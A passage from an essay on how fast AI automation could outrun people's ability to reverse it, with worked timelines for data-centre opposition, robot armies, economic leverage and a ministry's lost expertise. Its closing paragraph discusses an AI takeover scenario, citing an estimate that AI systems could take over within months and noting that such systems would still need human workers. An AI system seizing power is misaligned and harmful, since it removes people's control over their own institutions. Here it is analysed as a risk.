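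Public opposition could delay every step. Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse*, an editorial from May 2026, describes furious opposition to new data centres. Goldman Sachs expects data centres' share of peak electricity demand in the United States to rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027. If enough towns refused to host new data centres, AI companies would have less computing power for research. Voters may also turn against AI before it causes mass unemployment. The editorial notes that competition from China eliminated perhaps 2 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, no more than a typical month's layoffs, yet it helped bring Donald Trump to office and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s.

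Governments can also promote AI without letting it displace workers. China has urged its companies to use AI but not to lay off workers. Such a policy might hold for decades on the slow timeline, as long as the companies could afford it. On the fast timeline, opponents would have less time to act, because AI could be adopted within three years, between two elections. An agreement to pause AI development would help more in that case, since it would delay adoption before anyone had lost a job or the power to block what a government does.

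### When reversal might stop being possible

People could lose the ability to reverse automation well before it is complete. Suppose an army replaces its 300,000 soldiers with robots at an even pace between 2030 and 2033. By 2031, it would have 100,000 robots, far more than the few battalions that have been enough for some coups. If the robots obeyed one person and the remaining soldiers stood aside, it could be too late to reverse the change two years before the last soldier was replaced.

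People could lose their economic leverage even sooner. In the earlier example of a general strike for clinics, the ruler stopped giving in once revenue from labour fell from 80 to 60, a quarter of the way to zero. If that revenue fell evenly to zero over the adoption period, the ruler would stop giving in within nine months on the fast timeline and within four years on the slow one.

Skills would last longer. Suppose a ministry stops recruiting when adoption begins, 8% of its remaining experts leave each year, and it needs half of the original number to run without software. On the fast timeline, 78% of the experts would remain after three years (0.92³), so the ministry could still take the work back in 2033 if somebody with power ordered it to. On the slow timeline, it would fall below half in 2068, seven years before automation was complete. A slow change would give people more warning,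 but the ministry would lose more of its expertise along the way.

The Hindustan Times editorial similarly argues that governments should tax or share the profits from AI early, before the people who collect them become too powerful. It warns that if governments wait for conclusive evidence of mass job losses, they will act too late.

An AI takeover might happen before states replace people with machines. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The newsletter describes it as realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass a point of no return in 2027. Machines that seized power so early would face the same shortage of robots as a human dictator, so they would still need people to run power stations and repair data centres, at least until they had built replacements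 for those workers.
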